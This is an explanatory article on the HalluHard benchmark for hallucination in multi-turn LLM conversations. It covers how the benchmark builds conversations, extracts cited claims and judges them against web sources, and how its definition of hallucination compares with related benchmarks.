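# How HalluHard checks multi-turn model answers for hallucinated claims

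## The conversations that HalluHard grades

HalluHard is a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with a fixed scoring procedure) that measures how often large language models hallucinate in conversation. A hallucination is, roughly, a fluent but unsupported factual statement, such as a reference to a court ruling that does not exist or a finding credited to a journal article that does not contain it. Dongyang Fan, Sebastien Delsad, Nicolas Flammarion and Maksym Andriushchenko published the benchmark in February 2026. They are from EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, and two German research centres, the ELLIS Institute Tübingen and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

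HalluHard has 950 prepared questions, called seed questions. Each one opens a conversation of three turns, where a turn is one question and its answer. The target model, which is the language model under test, writes the answers. A second language model, the user model, stands in for a person and writes the second and third questions. An automatic judge then checks the answers against material on the web. The team tested models released between August and December 2025. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, even the most reliable of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with search switched on, had a hallucination rate of roughly 30 percent.

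### Why short questions were no longer enough

Many earlier tests of factual accuracy used short questions, asked one at a time. One of these is SimpleQA, which Wei, Nguyen and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). Every SimpleQA question has a single indisputable answer, so a grader only has to mark the response correct, incorrect or not attempted. To make the test hard, the OpenAI team looked for questions that GPT-4 got wrong. *HalluLens* (2025), another hallucination benchmark, reports that SimpleQA has 4,326 questions and that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored under 40 percent accuracy on it.

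Models score higher on SimpleQA when they can search the web. The Decoder, in its article on HalluHard, reports that with search a preview version of GPT-4o reached 90 percent and GPT-5-thinking reached 95.1 percent. An estimated 3 percent of SimpleQA's items are themselves faulty, so the practical ceiling is near 97 percent. That leaves about two points for improvement, which is too little to distinguish one good model from another.

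However, "nearly solved" holds only when models can use search. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) removed wrong labels and duplicates from SimpleQA, evened out its mix of topics, and kept 1,000 questions to test what models recall from training. In September 2025, the best result was an F1 score of 55.6, from Gemini 2.5 Pro. (F1 here combines the share of all questions that a model answers correctly with the share of its attempts that are correct.) Models therefore still failed to recall many of the facts tested. Search supplied those facts, and an isolated fact with one fixed answer is among the easiest things to look up.

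People usually ask language models for explanations, get several paragraphs back and then ask something else. Fan and colleagues object to past benchmarks partly because models already scored close to the maximum, and partly because those benchmarks stop after one turn and rely on judges with limited means of checking. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) provides independent evidence that short questions miss errors. It compares how 16 models answer the same factual questions in isolation and inside a more complex request. A model can give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked only for that, but fail to give it correctly in an account of his life. Accuracy also depended on a fact's position in the answer, and correct and incorrect answers tended to come in runs. The experiment did not involve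 multi-turn conversations or citations. Still, if one error makes the next more likely within a single answer, there is good reason to test what happens when the user asks a follow-up question that builds on that answer.

### Where the seed questions come from

The 950 seed questions cover four fields in which an invented detail can do real damage: 250 concern legal cases, 250 research papers, 250 medical guidelines and 200 coding.

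The legal questions build on a set from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), which tested commercial legal research tools. The researchers registered their questions publicly before running them, so they could not select only the ones the tools got wrong. Some are textbook questions, such as "What are the four fair use factors?" Others take a multiple-choice item from a bar exam course and drop the choices, or restate a question that the US Supreme Court had agreed to decide. Another group covers law that had recently changed, such as whether a private party can sue under Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act in the Eighth Circuit, one of the regional federal appeals courts. These questions are hard for a model whose training text mostly predates the change. The set has 202 questions, fewer than the 250 legal questions in HalluHard, and the HalluHard team also cites the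 State Bar of California's archive of past exams.

The research questions require answers based on specific academic works and cover a wide range of subjects. In reply, target models cited works including a 1992 article in a physics teaching journal, a 2006 book by the psychologist Carol Dweck and a 2016 review of leptoquarks, a hypothetical kind of particle. The medical questions concern guidelines, in which health authorities and specialist societies recommend how to diagnose or treat a condition. A good answer to these must match each recommendation to the guideline it comes from.

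For coding, HalluHard followed *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025), a study of code that calls on nonexistent software packages. Such code is a security risk because an attacker can register the invented package name and put malicious code behind it. Each prompt in the study combines a task with an opening phrase that has a blank for the programming language. One opening phrase asks for five libraries that do a given job, so the target model may keep listing names after the real ones run out. The tasks range from parsing XML quickly to creating a table in StrombergDB, a database that does not exist. The study used JavaScript, Python and Rust. HalluHard keeps Python and adds Elixir, R and Scala, which all have less public code than Python.

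That choice of languages fits the rest of the benchmark, which favours obscure material throughout. The Decoder lists niche knowledge, along with sensitive subjects and multi-turn conversation, as one of the ways the benchmark is meant to stay difficult for later models. In a side experiment, the HalluHard team wrote 350 short questions, some about invented things, such as a nonexistent paper or painting, and some about real but little-known ones, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations and works by minor artists in local galleries. Models often declined to answer questions about the invented items, and gave wrong answers more often about the obscure real ones. The team's explanation is that the training data contains nothing about an invented title but a little about an obscure paper, which is enough to prompt a guess but not enough to make it correct. The experiment did not test this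 hypothesis directly. Even so, the results justify the choice of obscure material, since a benchmark full of famous facts or pure inventions would miss the kind of question that models most often get wrong.

Obscurity depends on the model, though. A paper that was in no model's training data in 2025 may be in the training data of a model released a year later, which can make the same seed question easier.

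### From one question to three turns

Fan and colleagues build every conversation with the same loop:

1. The seed question goes to the target model, which writes an answer. The question and the answer together form the history of the conversation.
2. The user model receives that history and writes one follow-up question.
3. The target model receives the history and the follow-up question, and writes a second answer. The new question and answer join the history.
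4. Steps 2 and 3 run once more, which gives the third turn.

Let *q*ᵢ be the question in turn *i*, *r*ᵢ the answer, and *H*ᵢ the history after that turn. After the first turn, the history is *H*₁ = (*q*₁, *r*₁). In each later turn, the user model produces *q*ᵢ from *H*ᵢ₋₁, the target model produces *r*ᵢ from *H*ᵢ₋₁ and *q*ᵢ, and the history becomes *H*ᵢ = *H*ᵢ₋₁ ∪ (*q*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ).

The project's website illustrates the loop with a conversation about hallucination. The first question is what people mean when they say that language models hallucinate, and the model replies with a definition and cites a survey article. The second question asks for a straightforward benchmark, and the model names SimpleQA. The last question describes SimpleQA as rather simplistic and asks about open-ended text, and the model suggests a benchmark called LongFact. Each follow-up question builds on something in the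 previous answer, as a person's would.

The user model follows written instructions. In the legal domain, its role is an assistant that helps continue a conversation about legal cases, and it must write one question that a practitioner or law student might naturally ask next. The question should build on the conversation so far, avoid being generic or repetitive, and focus on specific precedents, cases or principles. This focus on specifics probably makes the conversations harder as they go on, because a question about one precedent leaves less room for safe generalities than a question about an area of law.

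The user model writes the second and third questions based on what the target model has just answered. Target models therefore share the same seed questions but get different follow-ups, so comparisons between them use identical material only in the first turn. Errors can also carry over between turns. The user model is not instructed to check anything, so if the first answer cites a ruling that does not exist, the next question may well be about that ruling. The false citation also stays in the conversation history that the target model receives before it answers again. Fan and colleagues found that, depending on the model, between 3 and 20 percent of incorrect references from the first turn came back in later turns, which a single-turn test cannot detect.

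### The demand for citations

Open-ended answers can't be graded by simply comparing them with a reference text, because two good replies to the same legal question may discuss different cases in a different order. HalluHard therefore requires the target model to name its sources, and it includes this instruction with every question, both the seed question and the follow-ups.

The legal version requires the target model to cite relevant cases or statutes, where they exist, with pinpoint citations, which give the exact page or paragraph. Each sentence that relies on a legal authority or another outside source must end with its citation. A reference list at the end of the answer may include only works already cited in the text.

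Requiring sources turns an essay into statements that a reader can check one at a time. If a sentence says how a court decided a point and names the case and page, anyone can find the page and see whether the decision is there. The subject can be obscure because each statement comes with its evidence, so nobody has to prepare a correct answer beforehand. The requirement also makes the task harder than ordinary question answering. A target model without web search has to produce volume numbers, years and page numbers from memory, and a person who only wanted an explanation might never have asked for them. HalluHard's scores therefore apply to answers for which the user demands sources, as is common in law, medicine and research but much less so in casual use.

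### A language model as judge

In the three domains with citations, the team's test runs produced up to 4,500 statements to judge per target model, and the team tested 17 model configurations. HalluHard relies on an automatic judge because no small group of people could read that many sources.

HalluHard uses an automatic judge, a language model that receives a statement, evidence and written rules for deciding, and returns a verdict with a short explanation. The judge runs on GPT-5-mini, a small model from OpenAI, and can search the web. It may also hallucinate, but results elsewhere give some reason for confidence. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked 29 models about his own life, where he could recognise every error, and then tested language models as judges of the answers. The best were highly accurate at identifying the known hallucinations, with an F1 score of 0.93. However,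 his biography is a narrow subject, and a judge of legal and scientific citations must also find the right document and understand it.

The judge gives each claim its own verdict, whatever the quality of the text around it. A claim is a statement taken from an answer together with the source cited for it. In the website's sample conversation, the answer about SimpleQA says that the benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cites the paper by Wei and colleagues. The paper exists and the citation is correct, but SimpleQA requires answers that do not change over time, so the claim counts as a hallucination. A grader who gave the whole answer a single mark could easily have missed the error, since the answer is sensible and the source is real.

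C4DT's *HalluHard* (2026), an entry in the software catalogue of EPFL's Center for Digital Trust, lists separate scripts for generating the answers, judging them and producing the report. In the legal, research and medical domains, a language model first extracts the cited statements from each answer, and the procedure selects up to five of them at random. The judge then searches the web for each cited source and, where it can, opens the full text, including PDFs. It marks the claim as a hallucination if the source does not exist as cited or does not support the statement. For coding, the judge reads the whole answer at once and looks for packages, installation steps and function calls that are not real. The target model's hallucination rate is the share of claims that fail or, in coding, the share of answers that fail.

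## What counts as a hallucination

*HalluHard* (Fan et al.) defines hallucination by groundedness alone, counting any output "not supported by either in-parameter knowledge or the in-context documents". In-parameter knowledge is what the model absorbed from its training data and stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In-context documents are texts available to the model while it answers, such as a file from the user or a page from a web search. A statement supported by either source is not a hallucination. The definition covers only some of the errors that occur when a model never learned a fact, learned an outdated version, or combined correct facts badly.

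### Support and truth are different things

The definition does not mention truth. Fan and colleagues write that it agrees with the definition in *HalluLens*, which uses an example to distinguish hallucinations from factual errors. A user asks about the latest Summer Olympics, and a model whose training data ends in September 2023 answers that they took place in Tokyo in 2021. This was wrong by late 2024, because Paris had hosted the Games that summer. But the answer matches the training data, so *HalluLens* calls it a failure of factuality and not a hallucination. A true statement can also lack support, as when a model invents a date for an obscure treaty and happens to get it right.

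Fan and colleagues also set aside three other sources of error: retrieval problems, such as a search component returning irrelevant documents; stale or skewed training data; and faulty reasoning (their example is 1 + 1 = 3). They argue that these errors involve different abilities and need separate tests. The remedies also differ. A model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer when it is unsure, but, as *HalluLens* points out, this adds nothing to what it knows.

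The explanation of hallucination on the project's website, HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, is worded less carefully than the paper's. It describes hallucination in passing as "ungrounded factual mistakes", which requires a statement to be both unsupported and wrong, so the lucky guess about the treaty would not count. The judge's instructions are closer to the paper, since they don't require the judge to decide whether a statement is true.

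### From the definition to a test

Nobody can see directly whether a statement has support in a model's parameters. Fan and colleagues get from their definition to a workable test with the following argument:

1. Checking a statement against a model's training data is difficult in practice.
2. The HalluLens team used Wikipedia as a stand-in. They wrote questions from its articles and assumed that most advanced models had trained on them.
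3. A model may have learned about the same subject elsewhere, so a conflict with Wikipedia does not prove a conflict with the training data.
4. The model should therefore name its own source for each factual statement, and the judge should check that source.
5. If the source can be found and contains the material, this is evidence that the model drew on it. If the source cannot be found, the reference is a hallucination.

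The models that HalluHard tested came from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, which do not publish their full training data, so the models' answers could not be checked against it. A partial check is possible for some open models. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that compares the answers of the OLMo models with everything they were trained on, which for the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 means 3.2 billion documents. The tool highlights stretches of an answer that also occur in the training data and shows the documents that contain them. It can miss documents that support a statement in different words.

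The objection to Wikipedia is sound and follows from *HalluLens*'s own rule that output is not a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. For example, if Wikipedia gives one date for a battle and a history book in the training data gives another, a model that repeats the book's date contradicts Wikipedia without hallucinating.

HalluHard makes a similar assumption, but only in choosing its questions. Fan and colleagues wrote the research questions from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023, so that the models would have seen those papers in training. Publication before the training cutoff makes this likely but does not guarantee it. The verdict depends on whichever source the model names, which may be a different paper. This is an advantage over a fixed reference text, as long as the statement actually came from the named source.

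### What a matching source shows

If the judge finds the cited document and it supports the statement, Fan and colleagues take this as evidence that the model drew on that document. Research on models that answer from supplied documents gives reason to doubt this inference.

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement. It is faithful if the document was also among those the model retrieved and had a causal effect on the statement. In their example, a model asked for the capital of Germany answers "Berlin" and cites a document that names Berlin as the capital. The same answer and citation could appear whether the model got the answer from the document or already knew it and picked a document that agreed, which Wallat and colleagues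 call post-rationalization. In their experiments, up to 57 percent of citations were post-rationalized.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured how often models answer from memory instead of using the passages they are given. They gave a model a question with five retrieved passages, then looked for a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the passages and the model's answer. They replaced that value with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. They counted the new answer as coming from the passages if it gave the false value, and from memory if it repeated the original. Across six small open models, between 1.2 and 15.7 percent of the answers that could be classified came from memory.

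Those percentages depend on how far the researchers moved the date. The main results used shifts of 18 to 40 years. With shifts of two to five years, the share for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model fell from 13.3 to 8.5 percent. More important for HalluHard, between 89 and 100 percent of the four larger models' answers from memory still carried a citation, about the same share as among answers taken from the passages. When nobody has edited the passages, an answer from memory will usually agree with the passage it cites, so checking whether the passage supports the answer cannot show whether the answer came from the passage or from memory.

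Asking the model where it got its answer may not help much. In *Context or Knowledge* (2026), a model answers "Paris" to a question about France's capital whether or not the document it is given is relevant. It gives the document as its source when the document names Paris, and its own knowledge otherwise. It could evidently answer without the document, so its report may reflect what the document contains more than how it produced the answer. Training models to search and give correct answers does not seem to help either. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compares three search agents trained this way with the models they were built from, on four datasets each. None of the 12 comparisons showed a reliable fall in post-rationalization, and one showed a rise of three percentage points.

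These experiments weaken Fan and colleagues' inference about origins, but they cast much less doubt on HalluHard's verdicts, because the definition counts knowledge from training as support. If a model already knew a fact and then attached a suitable document to it, the statement was grounded, and the judge is right to accept it. Without web search, every answer comes from memory. A model may have learned what a court decided from a textbook and never have seen the ruling it cites, but the training data still supports the statement. The judge is wrong only when a statement has no basis at all and happens to match the cited source. That should be rare for detailed claims about obscure works and more common for safe, general claims about famous ones.

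An exact quotation would reduce this risk further. Fan and colleagues write that they "require models to provide verbatim source quotations". However, the generation prompt in their appendix, which is worded for legal questions, asks for inline pinpoint citations but not verbatim quotations, so a model can comply by paraphrasing. The website's sample claim about SimpleQA is a paraphrase, and the judge is instructed to accept paraphrases clearly equivalent to the source. A model without search can hardly reproduce a long sentence word for word unless that sentence was in its training data, but it can paraphrase a well-known ruling after reading almost anything about it. The test in the prompts therefore gives weaker evidence of where a claim came from than verbatim quotations would.

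### What a wrong citation shows

The reverse inference is weaker. If the cited source does not exist or does not contain the statement, the statement may still come from the training data, because a model can reproduce a fact from training but cite the wrong source for it.

*Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that this happens. The paper tests whether models can cite documents from their training without looking anything up. One of its question sets, SciQAG, has questions about scientific papers, each with one expected source. GPT-4.1 scored 93.0 out of 100 for the accuracy of its answers and 0.0 for the precision of its citations. The gap is probably exaggerated, because GPT-4.1 graded its own answers for accuracy, and a citation counted only if it matched the expected paper, even when another paper supported the answer equally well.

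A comparison within one smaller model is more convincing. Huang and colleagues continued training two versions of Qwen-2.5-7B on the same collection of documents. The first was trained on each passage followed by its document's title. The second was also trained on generated questions and answers that linked facts to titles. On SciQAG, the two versions had nearly the same accuracy, 65.7 and 66.6, but citation precision was 2.4 for the first and 32.6 for the second. Answering correctly and citing the right source are therefore at least partly separate abilities.

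Some citation errors are too small to suggest that anything was invented. In one case from the *HalluHard* appendix, a model cited a 1992 physics education article by Heller and Hollabaugh as pages 637 to 644. The judge found that the article ends on page 645 and rejected the reference, although a human annotator had accepted it. Under HalluHard's rules, a rejected reference makes the whole claim a hallucination, even though a page number that is off by one is almost no evidence of whether the model learned the article's content.

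A good reply to this objection is that a model citing an article for a sentence asserts two things, the sentence itself and that the article supports it. If the article is invented, the second assertion has no support, whether or not the first is true. Fan and colleagues' wording fits this reading, since they call a source that cannot be found a "reference hallucination". On this reading, HalluHard tests a statement together with its source. A failed claim shows that the cited source does not support the statement, which matters to a lawyer or doctor who wants to rely on the citation, but it does not show that the model made up the statement.

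### Four hard cases

The definition and the test usually agree when a model invents both a statement and its source, but they can disagree when only the statement or only the source is faulty.

**A true statement with a wrong citation.** Magesh and colleagues give the example "The right to same sex marriage is protected under the U.S. Constitution", with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*. The sentence is true, but *Obergefell v. Hodges* established the right, and *Miranda* concerns police questioning. The correct rule was surely in any recent model's training data, so under the definition the sentence is grounded and only the link to *Miranda* is not. The test gives a single verdict on the sentence and its citation, so the claim as a whole is a hallucination.

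A false statement does not count as a hallucination if the cited source supports it. If a guideline contains a mistaken dose and a model repeats the dose and cites the guideline, the claim is grounded under the definition and passes the test. The same applies to outdated law. In an example from Magesh and colleagues, the legal research tool Lexis+ AI relied on the "undue burden" standard for abortion restrictions, which comes from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. The Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022. The tool linked to a different case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which describes the *Casey* standard and has not been overturned. A claim that only repeated the description in *Reynolds* would pass HalluHard's test. The definition deliberately leaves out stale information, so a low hallucination rate does not guarantee correct legal advice.

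**A true statement with no citation** is grounded if the model learned it in training. HalluHard gives no verdict on it, because the judge only receives statements that come with a source. For the same reason, HalluHard never counts a made-up statement without a citation, even though it is a hallucination under the definition.

A model may cite a source for a correct inference that the source does not state. Suppose a statute covers every employer with more than 50 staff, and a model cites it for the claim that it covers a particular hospital with 400 staff. The claim is correct, but the statute does not mention the hospital. The definition of hallucination leaves open whether a source supports only what it states or also what follows from it. Fan and colleagues treat bad reasoning as a separate problem, so it would be odd to count good reasoning as hallucination. But the judge's instructions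 forbid it to infer details that the source does not state explicitly, so the claim about the hospital would probably fail.

The *HalluHard* appendix contains a real case of this kind. A target model cited Carol Dweck's 2006 book for advice on letting physics students struggle with a problem, and added sample prompts such as "Can you draw a diagram?" The judge found the general idea in the book but not the prompts, which it described as plausible applications of Dweck's ideas. It rejected the claim, which the human annotators had accepted. Another claim attributed a general rule about puns in trademarks to a court ruling on the product name "Fish-Fri". This time the judge accepted the claim, and the human annotator rejected it as a generalisation that the ruling does not make. The strict ban on inference is therefore not applied consistently.

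The ban also makes the test count an error that the definition excludes. A model may read a real ruling correctly, draw a wrong conclusion from it and cite the ruling for that conclusion. This is faulty reasoning, which Fan and colleagues say is not hallucination, but the judge should mark the claim as hallucinated because the ruling does not support it. The test has no step that separates a bad deduction from an invented detail, so HalluHard's rates probably include both.

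### How other researchers define it

The meaning of "hallucination" has shifted as language models have changed. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to machine translation research, where it described translations unrelated to the original sentence. In summarisation research, it came to mean content that the source document did not support, even if true. Later researchers applied it to statements that were simply false. HalluHard's definition is closer to the older usage, but adds the training data as a second possible source.

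*HalluLens* divides hallucinations into two kinds. An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the training data and neither supported nor refuted by the input, such as a description of a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist. An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input. In the paper's example, a document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, the user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. Although this answer is true, it is a hallucination because it contradicts the document the user asked about.

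Fan and colleagues describe their definition as aligned with this one, but the definitions differ on the Paris answer. HalluHard's definition requires support from only one of the two places, and the model learned about Paris in training, so the definition, taken literally, does not count the answer as a hallucination. The difference appears deliberate, since Fan and colleagues argue elsewhere in the paper that keeping to a supplied text is partly a test of how well a model follows instructions.

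Magesh and colleagues define hallucination for legal research, where the user needs both the right answer and a valid authority for it. They first mark a response as correct, incorrect or a refusal, then check the citations of correct responses. A correct response is grounded if its main statements validly cite relevant legal documents, ungrounded if those statements have no citations, and misgrounded if it misinterprets its sources or cites ones that don't apply. They count a response as a hallucination if it is incorrect or misgrounded. They count an ungrounded response as incomplete rather than a hallucination, because it makes no false claim about a source.

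The rule on misgrounded answers resembles HalluHard's test, and Magesh and colleagues give a strong reason for it. LexisNexis, the company behind Lexis+ AI, had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which could be accurate in the narrow sense that the links led to real documents. But by that standard, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would never hallucinate. Magesh and colleagues also consider a real but irrelevant case potentially more dangerous than an invented one, because the user has to read it to notice the problem.

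Unlike HalluHard, the legal study also counts false statements as hallucinations. The researchers therefore had to establish the correct answer to each question, which was feasible with 202 questions and manual review. HalluHard doesn't require this because its judge only compares each claim with its source.

Liu and colleagues make truth central, but require the evaluator to specify where truth comes from. They call this the reference world, written *W*. It can be a document, a database, a game or the real world. A conflict policy, *P*, determines which source takes priority when sources disagree. For an input *x* and a claim *c*, a truth function returns one of three values:

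*T*(*x*, *c*) ∈ {true, false, unknown}, given *W* and *P*.

An output is a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false. Whether a claim counts as false can depend on the policy for which source takes priority when sources conflict. For example, suppose a passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model, when asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is a hallucination if the passage takes priority, but correct if real-world facts do.

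Another difference from HalluHard is that Liu and colleagues give a claim the value "unknown" when nobody can evaluate it, and do not automatically treat it as hallucinated. HalluHard's judge marks a claim as hallucinated when it cannot verify the source, unless the problem is technical, such as a blocked website. HalluHard therefore usually counts as "false" the claims that Liu and colleagues would call "unknown". This is reasonable for invented court rulings, which cannot be found because they do not exist, but it is harsher on real sources that are difficult to find online.

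*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) turned this definition into a benchmark. It tests models in grid-based games, in chess positions and on records of commands run on a Linux computer. The software has access to the full state of each world, so it can label every answer without a human or a language model as judge. Some questions ask what is directly visible, and others ask the model to predict the effects of an action. In the grid games, GPT-5.5 gave false answers to 0.4 percent of the questions about visible things and 25.3 percent of those about effects. HalluWorld counts both kinds of error as hallucinations, but under HalluHard's definition many of the errors about effects would count as faulty reasoning instead.

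HalluWorld avoids the problem of training data because it only checks whether an answer matches a world that the researchers control, but that world contains no case law or medical guidelines. HalluHard tests material that people rely on, but has to accept citations as imperfect evidence. The table applies the different definitions to the four hard cases, using the real world as the reference world for Liu and colleagues' definition.

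| Case | HalluHard's definition | HalluHard's test | Magesh and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True statement, wrong citation | Only the link to the source is hallucinated | Hallucination | Hallucination (misgrounded) | Hallucination, if the link counts as a claim |
| False statement from a false source | Not a hallucination | Not a hallucination | Hallucination (incorrect) | Hallucination |
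| True statement, no citation | Not a hallucination, if learned in training | No verdict | Incomplete | Not a hallucination |
| Correct inference, not in the source | Unclear | Hallucination, if the judge applies its rules strictly | Probably not a hallucination | Not a hallucination |

These differences make published rates risky to compare. Magesh and colleagues found in 2024 that specialised legal research tools hallucinated in 17 to 33 percent of responses. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had a rate of 33.0 percent with web search on the legal questions in *HalluHard*. The rate for the legal tools is a share of whole responses and includes false statements of law, while the *HalluHard* rate is a share of individual cited claims and includes correct statements with faulty citations.

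## Which statements are picked out for checking

Before HalluHard's judge checks an answer, a language model called the extractor turns the answer into a list of claims. HalluHard omits this step for coding answers. The extractor looks only for citations accompanied by a statement about the cited source's contents. The appendix of *HalluHard* contains the extractor's instructions for legal answers and describes those for research and medical answers as similar.

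### What the extractor records

For each citation that qualifies, the extractor fills in four fields:

- *type*: a case, a constitutional provision, a statute, an article or something else
- *content*: a passage copied from the answer, with both the statement and its citation
- *reference_name*: the name or citation of the source, as the answer gives it
- *holding_or_description*: what the source decides, requires or describes, according to the answer

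The last field must contain a statement, so the extractor skips any reference without one. This excludes bare "see also" lists and works that appear only in the bibliography. Without a statement, the judge would have nothing to compare with the source.

The second exclusion concerns sources that a target model lists at the end of its answer despite the instruction to cite within the text. The extractor can use a listed source only if something clearly connects it to a sentence, such as a matching number, a short name like "Brown" that the list gives in full, or a remark that the source supports the statement just before it. Otherwise the extractor must leave the source out and not guess. A wrong guess would pair a sentence with the wrong source and count the extractor's mistake against the target model. Claimify, the extraction method introduced in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation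 of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), similarly drops a whole sentence if it has several possible meanings and the context does not settle which one is right.

The extractor also skips hedges, expressions of uncertainty and comments about the answer itself. The judge's instructions include a second check for such statements, in case the extractor includes one by mistake.

Finally, each entry covers exactly one source. If a sentence cites three cases for a single point, it produces three claims.

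### A worked example

The answer below, the state of Westmark, and its laws and court cases are all invented. The answer responds to a question about what happens when a landlord does not return a tenant's deposit on time.

| Sentence in the invented answer | Claim? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Westmark does not limit the size of a deposit. | No | It has no citation. |
| 2. A landlord must return the deposit within 21 days (1). | Yes | The number leads to an entry in the source list. |
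| 3. A landlord who misses the deadline forfeits the deposit, owes the tenant double the amount and must pay the tenant's legal costs. *Harlow v. Penn*, 12 Westm. 301, 305 (1994). | Yes | It has a statement and a citation. |
| 4. See also *Ortiz v. Lane*, 15 Westm. 88 (1997). | No | It does not say what the court decided. |
| 5. Courts have excused short delays caused by illness. | No | Nothing connects it to a source. |
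| 6. *Cole v. Marsh* may have extended the rule to commercial leases, but I would need to check. | No | It expresses uncertainty. |

The answer ends with a source list: "(1) Westmark Housing Code § 14(b). *Reed v. Moss*, 20 Westm. 410 (2003)." *Reed v. Moss* may well be the source for sentence 5, but it has no number and nothing in the answer links it to that sentence, so the extractor must not assume the connection.

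Two of the six sentences become claims. The claim from sentence 3 has the type "case", and its content is the sentence with its citation. Its reference name is "*Harlow v. Penn*, 12 Westm. 301, 305 (1994)", and its description is the rule that a landlord who is late forfeits the deposit, owes double and pays the legal costs.

### What never reaches the judge

Sentence 1 has no citation, so an error in it would not affect the target model's hallucination rate. The scoring also does not penalize missing citations. A model that cites only the statements it is most likely to get right will therefore score better than one that follows the instructions and cites everything.

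Models differ in how many usable claims they supply. In the legal domain, the team judged up to five claims from each of 300 answers, for a maximum of 1,500 per model. GPT-5.2 supplied 1,267 claims with reasoning off and 1,477 at high reasoning effort. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied 1,184 at low effort, 316 below the maximum, so at least 64 of its answers had fewer than five usable claims. These counts do not show whether those answers were short, cautious or poorly cited.

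Excluding hedges is easier to defend. A hedge warns the user that a claim may be wrong, and a benchmark that penalized hedging would reward false confidence. The drawback is that the hallucination rate covers only what a model states firmly. If one model hedges on every obscure case and another cites them all with confidence, the judge checks only the second model's claims about those cases.

### How accurate the extraction is

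Fan and colleagues tested the extractor on 10 answers to research questions. Two postgraduate students independently listed the claims in these answers, and the team compared their lists with the extractor's. The extractor found 128 claims, 120 of which both students also found. Of the other eight, one student had overlooked four, both had overlooked three, and the last was a false positive. The extractor missed none of the claims that the students found.

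People and models agree less closely when they divide text into single facts. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators split 66 of 277 sentences into different numbers of claims, and ChatGPT usually produced more. HalluHard's task is probably easier because citations are visible in the text, whereas people can disagree about where one fact ends and the next begins.

But the sample was small, and the team published no such check for legal or medical answers. Legal answers may be harder because they often use shortened case names and notes.

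The comparison also did not test whether each claim made sense on its own. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) describes a manual check that did, in which two of its authors read 410 claims that a language model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one claim misstated the answer, but 13, or 3.2 percent, were unclear without the surrounding text. HalluHard could have the same problem, because its extractor copies passages verbatim and must not add anything. If a passage begins "This exception also covers", the judge may not be able to identify the exception.

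Missing context can reverse a verdict. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, a sentence mentions John Smith's support for government regulations in a podcast episode about electric vehicles. An extractor shortens this to "John Smith supports government regulations." A fact-checker then finds that Smith opposes regulation in another field, such as healthcare, and marks the claim false. HalluHard is less exposed to this problem because each claim names a source for the judge to look up.

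### Several assertions in one claim

Fan and colleagues call their claims "atomic". In the legal instructions, this means that each entry must contain one source, however much the answer says about it, whereas in this field the word usually means that each claim contains a single fact. The three assertions about *Harlow v. Penn* in sentence 3 of the invented answer therefore form one claim, which the judge must reject if any of them lacks support. The claim about Carol Dweck's book failed because its sample prompts lacked support.

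This rule makes the share of failed claims higher than the share of unsupported assertions. If a claim contains *k* assertions, and each is supported with probability *p* independently of the others, the probability that the whole claim passes is

*P*(pass) = *p*ᵏ.

If a claim contains three assertions that are each right 90 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. About 27 percent of such claims fail, although only 10 percent of the assertions are wrong.

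Real errors are not independent, because a model that has invented a ruling will probably get everything about it wrong. The share of claims that pass must be between 70 percent, if no claim contains more than one error, and 90 percent, if the three assertions are always right or wrong together.

This also affects comparisons between models. Two models whose assertions are each right 90 percent of the time, again independently, would be equally accurate. But if one attached two assertions to each citation and the other attached four, their failure rates would be 19 and 34 percent. Fan and colleagues observe that models with stronger reasoning tend to write longer and more detailed answers, but they do not report how many assertions a typical claim contains. Some of the difference between two models' scores could therefore come from how many assertions they attach to each citation.

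### Scoring single facts instead

The usual alternative goes back to Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They divide a text into atomic facts, which they define as short sentences that each convey one piece of information. They then check every fact against a trusted source. The score of a text *y* is

*f*(*y*) = (number of supported facts in *y*) / (number of all facts in *y*).

Min and colleagues applied this to biographies, with Wikipedia as the trusted source. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40 percent of them mixed supported and unsupported facts. ChatGPT scored 58.3 percent overall. The team argues against requiring every part of a text to be supported, because that rule hides large differences between models. In their example, a model with 66.7 percent of its facts right and a model with 10 percent right would both score zero.

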